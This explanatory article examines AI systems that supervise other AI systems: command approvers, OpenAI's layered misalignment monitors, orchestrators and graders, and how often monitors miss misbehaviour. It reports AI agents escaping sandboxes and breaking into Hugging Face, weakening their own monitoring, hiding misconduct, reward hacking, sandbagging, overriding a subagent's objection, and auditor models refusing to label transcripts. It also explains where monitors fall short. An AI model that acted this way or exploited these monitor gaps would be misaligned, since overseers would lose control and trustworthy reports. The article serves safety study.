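# Safety requirements for AI systems that control other AI systems

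## What does it mean for one AI system to control another?

AI systems now help supervise other AI systems. They filter chatbots' replies, approve or block software agents' commands, grade answers during training and direct teams of other agents. A *supervising system* is an AI system whose output permits, blocks, changes, directs, grades or reports on what another AI system does. The other system is the *supervised system*. Engineers have long held safety devices in factories, aircraft and cars to stricter standards than ordinary equipment, and it is an open question how far a similar rule should apply when the safety device is an AI model.

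Coding agents are the most familiar case. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and some of those commands can delete files or send private data to a public site. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In auto mode, simple rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks everything else. After a block, the coding agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

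Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) bases its case for the change largely on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Anthropic has a product to sell, and the testers may have taken less care than an engineer would at work because the code was not their own, but the gap is still wide.

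A user who accepts auto mode stops reading most commands and then relies on the classifier for much of their protection. If people rely on this second model in this way, what must its maker be able to show about it?

### Why people give this work to AI

A large part of the reason for having one AI system review another's actions is the number of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews permission requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where Codex can do limited damage. The other 720 needed permission to reach outside it, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex continued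 by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The paper estimates that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

People also become less attentive as they review more requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Real users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but people also avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks off, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command that begins with the word "python", which allows almost anything. Without an AI approver, then, commands would often run with little or no human scrutiny.

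Speed also limits human supervision. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs far too fast for a person to supervise. They add that real-time review of AI-written code is often not meaningful, because even the developers of a complex program may not understand what a change will do. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, count human thinking speed, attention to detail and reliability among the natural limits on what people can control. At the largest scale, nobody could do the reading by hand. For example, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitors cover all of its internal Codex traffic.

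These are good reasons to doubt that people can supervise AI systems unaided, but weaker reasons to trust a model to do it. Manheim and Homewood warn that meaningful supervision of some systems may not be possible by any method.

### Six configurations

A *configuration* is an arrangement of a supervising system, a supervised system and people, including who can stop what. Six configurations cover most cases.

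- An *output filter* checks what a model has produced before anyone receives it. A chatbot company, in an example from Song and colleagues, may run each reply through a classifier for unsafe text before sending it to the user.
- An *action approver* allows or blocks what an agent is about to do, as the classifier in Claude Code does with commands.
- An *after-the-fact reviewer* examines what an agent has already done and reports on it. One layer of the monitoring set out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) is a model that, by the account in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, checks an agent's reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn.
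- An *orchestrator* divides a job and directs other agents in doing the parts: a coding agent might send one subagent to search a program for a fault and another to write the tests.
- A *grader* scores the answers of a model in training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One model might mark another's replies to medical questions for accuracy.
- A *machine-stopping monitor* watches an AI system that runs a physical machine and can bring the machine to a halt, as when a monitor in a self-driving car orders it to pull over because a sensor has failed.

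A product can combine these forms of control. For example, Claude Code can act as an orchestrator that directs subagents, while another model acts as each subagent's action approver and decides which of its commands may run.

### Control and oversight

People use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood try to distinguish them. Control, in their usage, is the part of engineering and daily operation that can change what the system does, either before or while it runs. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy and management, through mechanisms such as audits, incident reports and liability. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects them, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to do better. Oversight can also help to prevent harm, but only if it leads to control. For example, an alarm that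 calls a person to a runaway process is of little use if the person cannot stop it.

Applied to the six configurations, the distinction gives the following picture.

| Configuration | When it acts | What it can typically do by itself | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Before the user receives a reply | Withhold or replace the reply | Control |
| Action approver | Before an action runs | Allow or block the action | Control |
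| After-the-fact reviewer | After a turn or a session | Report or raise an alert | Oversight |
| Orchestrator | Before and during the work | Assign and redirect tasks | Control |
| Grader | During training | Shape what the model learns | Control |
| Machine-stopping monitor | While the machine runs | Halt the machine or hand it over | Control |

The grader exercises control even though it doesn't act on the model while it is in use. Manheim and Homewood count training with human feedback as control exercised in advance, and a model that supplies the scores in place of people does the same job. If a company used the same grader only to score a test before release, that would be oversight, the category in which they place red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

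Whether something counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspection is oversight if the inspector is treated as separate from the line and correcting its output, but control if the inspector is treated as part of the system. An output filter raises the same difficulty. Song and colleagues note that an external filter against questions about bioweapons changes category depending on whether it is counted as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood think the choice matters because it affects how an organisation manages the system. It also matters to anyone drafting a rule, since a company that calls its filter a feature of the chatbot may never examine the filter separately.

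According to Manheim and Homewood, control needs either limits that someone has clearly defined beforehand or a person who judges in real time. The Claude Code classifier, an AI approver, fits neither description very well. It works from written rules, more than twenty by default, but it must also decide whether a loose request such as "clean up my branches" authorises a particular deletion. Manheim and Homewood would leave that kind of judgement to a person.

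### The control loop

Song and colleagues define control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. The supervising system observes, maintains some representation of the situation, acts, and then observes the result.

The Claude Code approver illustrates each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it observes only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The classifier uses what remains to infer what the user asked for, which places count as trusted, and what the command would actually do. It then allows or blocks the command. If it blocks the command, it observes the agent's next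 attempt, and the number of refusals determines when to bring in a person.

Manheim and Homewood emphasize the second step, which is easy to neglect in favor of the first and third, what the monitor can observe and what it can stop. They draw on the military strategist John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which nearly all the complexity lies in "orient", and they trace many familiar failures of human supervision to that phase. The approver's mistakes fit this rather well. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared work, but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for something the user had not mentioned.

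The structure of a configuration can also obscure who authorised a task. When an orchestrator hands a task to a subagent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. A task that no person requested then looks fully authorised to a classifier that monitors only the subagent. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the agent's choice can still be distinguished from the user's request.

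Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, to argue that safety guarantees are generally possible only if a controller is at least as complex as the system it controls. A small classifier is unlikely to be as complex as a large coding agent. It can partly compensate by blocking whole classes of action, good and bad alike, but users then get needless refusals.

The last step, taking in the result, needs more thought for physical machines than for software. A car may still need to be driven after a shutdown, so Song and colleagues point out that the shutdown may have to hand the driving to a specialised system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car that pulls over and waits for instructions, which depends on somebody being there to notice. If the operator switches to deliveries with nobody on board, the car may be stranded without anyone noticing.

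### Authority, timing, reliance and harm

Configurations differ in four properties that bear on how much anyone should demand of them.

*Authority* is what a supervising system can do by itself, from raising an alert to halting or redirecting the supervised system. It can vary within one product. When Claude Code delegates a task, the check before delegation can refuse it, but the check on the returned work only attaches a warning. OpenAI's documentation calls its approver "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it does not widen the agent's standing permissions. But the model now makes a decision that a person used to make, and its approval is enough to let a command run outside the sandbox.

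How useful that authority is depends on timing. Manheim and Homewood observe that control fails when harm arrives faster than the controller can react. A reviewer that reads the record an hour later may catch a fraudulent payment while the bank can still reverse it, but would be too late to recover a deleted database that has no backup.

*Reliance* is how far people drop other safeguards because the supervising system is there. The same classifier can make one user safer and another less safe. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who previously ran the agent with no checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for those who read every command carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Reliance also tends to grow. When Trębacz and colleagues wrote, the automatic reviewer already covered most use of the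 Codex desktop application inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed, and the share was rising.

The fourth property is the *harm at stake* if the supervising system fails. Anthropic graded incidents from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and irreversible damage to the whole company scores 10. The scale does not cover bodily injury, which is the main concern with a monitor that stops machines and one of the concerns behind the European legal term "safety component".

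### Misses and false alarms

A supervising system that allows or blocks another system's actions can make two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of bad actions that it allows, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would do harm, and the supervisor blocks 8 of the harmful actions and 5 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false alarm rate is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%. Because 5 of its 13 blocks were mistakes, a user might well find it too strict, even though it allowed a fifth of the harmful actions.

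Lowering an approver's false-alarm rate usually raises its miss rate, and vice versa. Anthropic published figures for its approver, which works in two stages. The first is quick and errs toward blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. The second stage uses more reasoning to reconsider only the flagged actions. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The same two stages missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which bad actions were tested.

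It can be worth accepting more missed faults to reduce interruptions, because people switch off tools that annoy them. OpenAI made the same choice with the model that reviews its engineers' code, accepting that it would catch somewhat fewer faults because users bypass a check that raises too many false alarms. This seems reasonable for a coding agent whose work someone can usually undo. But on a motorway both errors can injure people, since a monitor that misses a fault may let the car crash and one that stops the car for no reason may cause a collision behind it.

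## Where do AI systems already supervise other AI systems?

AI systems do much of their supervision of other AI systems inside the companies that build them. Developers use coding agents for their own research and engineering, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) argues that AI monitors are now the main oversight of these agents. Developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, sells a monitor and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about their own systems are consistent with the paper's claim.

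### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's system was much simpler in early 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a version from March in which a model built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for that test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI extended the monitoring to more of its work during a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment.

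On 29 October OpenAI published a description of the expanded system. The system looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour the company does not intend, such as deceiving someone, acting without permission or manipulating a test. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, Diario TI reports, it covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Examining all of this closely would take a great deal of computing, so the system has four layers that use increasing amounts of it, and the earlier layers select what the later ones examine.

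Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a language model's activations for worrying patterns. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it produces text. An agent can write misleading text, but a signal from inside the model is harder to fake, as Inc. Russia notes of a similar product from Goodfire. OpenAI has set its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms as a result.

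OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. This sample is too small to catch most individual failures. If the probes overlook 40 bad episodes, only about two will reach the next layer. The sample is more useful for exposing a recurring problem. If the probes overlook 60 episodes of the same kind, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that at least one will reach the next layer, although that layer must still recognise it.

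Two workloads, internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs on frontier (the most advanced) models, skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1, where OpenAI reviews all of their traffic more closely. NDTV Profit attributes the exception to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic or miss too much.

At Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted. For the two workloads that skip the probes, this review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A long turn can delay the review of an action considerably, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

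At Layer 2, an investigative agent examines anything the reviewer flags. Some alarming behaviour is innocent in context. For example, an agent that attacks a server may be doing what a security test requires. The investigator can check the purpose of the test, read the agent's full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox, while alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

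Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, other system records and information about earlier incidents. This helps because a transcript may not show everything that an agent's commands did on the network. OpenAI uses this layer only for sensitive workloads. Inc. Russia reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools to AI monitors, because a model that suspects another model is watching it may try to deceive the monitor.

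### Who receives the alerts

At the end of this process, a security investigator decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging is on for that workload. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically while people investigate. This pause is the strongest action described in accounts of the system. People then review the evidence, examine the affected systems and decide how to contain the problem.

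False alarms limit how often OpenAI can page people. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page a responder at any hour. The arrangement below combines that report with NDTV Profit's account of the layers.

| Workload | Layer 0 probes | Layer 3 comparison with outside evidence | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | Yes | At any hour |
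| Internal Codex traffic | Skipped | Yes | Paging is off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Working hours |
| Less sensitive workloads | Yes | No | Working hours |

Internal Codex traffic therefore gets some of the closest automated review, but nobody gets paged about the findings. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would be a substantial change in authority, because an agent can currently keep working while an alert goes unread, unless the alert is one of those that trigger an automatic pause.

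### Two tests of the monitors

OpenAI cites two incidents as evidence that the system works. The first is the attack on Hugging Face. The agents, which ran on a research model that OpenAI uses only internally, executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that investigated without payment from OpenAI, calls the attack a multi-day hack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, says the records were so large that nobody could have made sense of them without AI.

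OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the security team got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox. The real break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours later, and OpenAI believes responders would have had time to intervene.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to this attack, so it would have been surprising if the new monitors had missed it in the replay. The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI has closed a gap it knew about, but much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

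An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The July agents were taking part in an evaluation, and alerts from evaluations appear to reach people only in working hours. With 30 hours' warning, people could still act in time after a night's delay, but not after a whole weekend, unless the alert also paused the agents automatically.

The second incident is better evidence because the monitors caught it during the training run. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate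 while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several defences, alongside sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. In September the sandbox failed and the monitoring worked as a backup. But this is a single success, by OpenAI's own account, in the one workload where an alert can wake someone at any hour. It doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed.

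OpenAI tests for what its monitors miss, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but Diario TI found no detection rates in OpenAI's post. In the post's comparisons, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from a prompt it had optimised for Sol. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitoring system in use until 21 July and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits.

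### Models that approve commands

OpenAI's monitors mostly examine what an agent has already done, whereas the approvers in Claude Code and Codex decide whether to allow a command before it runs. OpenAI now requires its approver, Auto-review, for all internal Codex use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). This may be one reason OpenAI leaves paging off for Codex, since another model can refuse the riskiest commands before they run.

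Either approver can let a command run or refuse it without consulting anyone. The user still sets the task, can review the finished work, and decides what to do when the agent stops and asks. Outside OpenAI, users can choose whether to use an AI approver.

Anthropic's published miss rates for its approver range from 5.7% to 17%, depending on the test. The 17% rate comes from 52 real dangerous actions and is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is very uncertain. Even if those actions were a fair sample, about nine misses would be compatible with a true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

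At the approver's false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 250 actions in a session will on average have one action wrongly refused. This usually does little harm, but a single harmful action that the approver wrongly allows may delete something that nobody can restore.

OpenAI's snapshot, in which Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, does not provide an equivalent error rate. The approval rate could be high because nearly all the requests were harmless or because the reviewer was too lenient. To find out which, somebody has to judge independently which requests deserved a refusal.

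Outsiders have begun to test approvers too. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's approver. Anthropic implemented the resulting recommendations. Apollo's summary has no error rates, but it identifies several design choices that developers of approvers have to make.

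An AI system that approves another agent's actions has to decide when to step in. Suppose an agent adds a line to a program that will erase customer records the next time the program runs. The approver could block the edit, but blocking all such edits would also stop many drafts that never cause harm. If it waits until the agent runs the program, it has fewer chances to prevent the damage. The approver also needs to know where information may safely go, so it must be able to tell private destinations from public ones and a development copy from the live service. More context helps with these judgements, but it also raises the cost, slows the decision and gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

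Approvers have also started to protect other supervising systems. In October OpenAI disclosed that its coding agents had twice weakened misalignment monitoring during ordinary engineering work. It then instructed Auto-review specifically to detect and block such attempts. It also plans to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. The monitoring now depends partly on Auto-review, so an attempt that Auto-review misses could weaken the monitoring that might otherwise have caught it.

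Companies without their own approver can buy one. In February 2026, Apollo launched Watcher, which connects to tools such as Claude Code and Codex and checks an agent's next action. A fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can ask a person to confirm the action or block it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents. Rules that applied only to developers of frontier models would not cover suppliers like these.

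### Monitoring customers' use

Anthropic and OpenAI also run monitors on what customers do with their models. These monitors usually have less authority than an approver. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation right after each of its replies. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the case, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It is a borderline case of one AI system supervising another, since the same model writes the replies and rates the conversation.

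On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the benchmark is another AI classifier, the true miss rate could be higher or lower than 22%. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that both systems overlooked, and some of the flags that self-assessment did not match may have been wrong. A 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations, so human reviewers need the priority scores to decide where to start.

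BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment as a passive system that runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and flags cases for further investigation, while separate safeguards handle blocking in real time.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an Anthropic service in public beta, uses an automated monitor to look for harmful patterns across many requests that might each seem harmless alone (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). The monitor can detect deliberate misuse as well as agents that go beyond what their users intended. When it finds something, it creates an alert record for the customer's security team to investigate. Anthropic calls this record a "Safety Case", although it is not a safety case in the engineering sense. The record contains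 neither the prompts nor the replies, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

The customer's team must therefore decide whether an alert is serious and how to respond. On some cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider operates the safeguards. This can make it harder to say who is responsible for a missed incident, because Anthropic may have launched the service while the cloud provider runs it and the customer responds to its alerts.

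OpenAI uses a version of its layered monitoring for outside customers who use tools with its most capable models. Unlike the internal system, this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams. This works well when an agent has overstepped its instructions, because the user has good reason to stop it, but it offers much less protection if the user wanted the harmful result.

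### An orchestrator and a grader

OpenAI's coding agents also act as orchestrators. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in October, a researcher asked an agent to build evaluation tasks from employees' feedback and set a condition on how to do it. The agent used a subagent for part of the work. The parent agent first decided against one step, and the subagent agreed and warned against it. The parent later ordered the step anyway, and the subagent carried it out. The parent had the authority to direct the work and override an objection, while the researcher had to rely on the parent's incomplete account of what had happened.

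Anthropic uses Claude as a grader. The company said in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses using its constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and that these rankings can help train later versions of Claude. The grader's judgements can therefore influence how the next model behaves in every conversation, although the grader never blocks a command. People still write the constitution, design the training and decide whether to release the result.

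OpenAI avoids using its misalignment monitors as graders because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it has seen agents do this. When a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. As a result, training may keep rewarding the behaviour the monitor caught until a person changes the task or stops the run.

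## How often do supervising AI systems fail, and in what ways?

Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires knowing which actions were bad, and companies rarely know this about their own traffic. Researchers therefore collect transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, and have people label the bad ones. On these tests, strong monitors have missed between almost none and about half of the misbehaviour, depending on what the agent did and what the monitor could read.

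### Misses on labelled transcripts

METR (2025) had started using language models to check its own evaluations but could not tell how well they did, so it built a test set called MALT. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Most are harmless, and the rest show mainly two kinds of misbehaviour. In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a good score by exploiting the task instead of doing it. One agent told to speed up a program for training a model handed in the original model as the result. In *sandbagging*, an agent deliberately does worse than it could, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

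METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking by searching for odd scores and suspicious words and then reading each run. It found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce some. Another model then edited Claude's written reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction.

Each monitor was a language model with a simple prompt. It read a transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR compared the monitors at a threshold where 5% of harmless transcripts raise an alarm, about as many false alarms as its researchers could check during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% figure is fairly uncertain. If it covers all 103 cases, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

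A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran these tests with two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

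Newer models can't fully explain the better result on reward hacking, because GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor. METR has published only the transcripts of tasks that were already public, so the two teams may have scored different cases. The newer models made little difference on sandbagging, perhaps because the transcripts often contain no evidence of it. METR points out that a model pretending to be weak can leave the same transcript as one that really is weak, and that catching it might require comparing its performance across many tasks.

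Monitors also miss some cheating that should be easy to catch. One agent in METR's data was supposed to make a program run faster but instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0 and praised its valid optimisations. But all of Hall and Thompson's monitors caught an agent in another run that rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass. METR expects better prompts, extra training and more capable models to remove many of the obvious misses.

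Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have worked, but the researchers kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company, did label the transcripts, so a company that upgraded its monitor from Opus 4.8 to one of the newer models could find that it no longer returned verdicts. If the surrounding software treated a missing verdict as "nothing wrong", it would miss any misbehaviour in the transcripts the monitor refused to label.

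### False alarms when bad actions are rare

A 5% false alarm rate causes little trouble in a test set like MALT. Among the transcripts that people checked by hand, 1,676 contain some labelled behaviour and 1,014 are harmless. If a monitor caught 80% of the transcripts with labelled behaviour and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, more than nine in ten of its alerts would be correct.

Ordinary work contains far less misbehaviour. Suppose agents take one million actions, of which 100 are bad, and the same monitor checks them all. It catches 80 of the bad actions. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 49,995. The reviewers receive 50,075 alerts, of which only about one in 626 is real.

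At five minutes each, checking all the alerts would take more than 4,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. The reviewers would also struggle to stay attentive, as Anthropic's testers did, because they would see hundreds of false alarms for each real one. They would never see 20 of the bad actions.

The share of bad actions matters a great deal here. The table varies only that share and keeps the monitor the same.

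| Bad actions per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |

MALT's rates are for whole transcripts, so they may not hold for single actions. Misbehaviour is also more common per session than per action, because a session counts as bad if even one of its hundreds of actions is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%. Each of these rates corresponds to the third row of the table, where a quarter of the alerts are real, which a team could work with.

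Hall and Thompson added a second dataset to look at this kind of everyday use, made up entirely of risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild". OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the study, so 40% of alerts would be real. The monitor in the table would produce the same share if about 4% of cases were bad. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, because false alarms multiply as the monitor gets stricter, but they think the same models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

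It may seem odd that a monitor can be bad at the first job and good at the second. But to estimate how common misbehaviour is, nobody has to know which alerts are real. If a monitor catches a share *t* of bad cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and *p* is the share of cases that are bad, then the share it flags is

*q* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

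For example, if a monitor catches 80% of bad sessions (*t*), wrongly flags 5% of good ones (*f*), and flags 8% of all sessions, about 4% of the sessions are bad. The method becomes unreliable when bad cases are very rare. If one action in 10,000 is bad, and a company believes its false alarm rate is 5% when it is really 5.1%, the company will overestimate the number of bad actions by a factor of about 14.

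The obvious remedy is to lower the false alarm rate. For half of the alerts in the million-action example to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.008% while the monitor still caught as many bad actions. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would need to run the monitor on about 37,000 harmless actions without a single false alarm. MALT has 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have checked. METR presumes that another 8,229 are harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which is far too many for this test.

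Another remedy is to send the alerts to a second monitor, as OpenAI does with its layers. If the second monitor has the same error rates, it passes on 64 of the 80 real alerts and about 2,500 of the false ones. One alert in 40 is then real, a big improvement, but the two monitors together miss 36 bad actions instead of 20. This calculation also assumes that the second monitor's mistakes are independent of the first's, and two similar models may well be wrong about the same cases.

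### Taking the agent's side

When METR used AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, one of its AI analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a different kind of error. It would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the agents' transcripts and files. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and some 1.2 million file fragments. In its report, which Hall and Thompson quote, METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made errors nobody caught.

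This could happen because an agent's transcript is full of its own explanations of what it is doing and why. A reader who starts at the beginning gets the agent's version of events first and may never ask whether the agent had permission. METR doesn't say how often the problem occurred, so it could have affected one analysis in three or one in thirty. METR also admits that the AI analysts' reports probably influenced its own impressions, which is serious when the humans cannot read most of the evidence themselves.

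Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records from a security simulation where an agent, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the monitor accepted plausible justifications in the agent's reasoning. This would fit METR's experience, and the same risk led Anthropic to hide the agent's explanations from its approver. Another is that models from the same family have similar blind spots, which AISI raises as a risk. If an agent breaks a rule because it doesn't see anything wrong with the action, a monitor from the same family may read the same reasoning and agree. Engineers call this a *common-cause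 failure*, in which one cause makes both systems fail.

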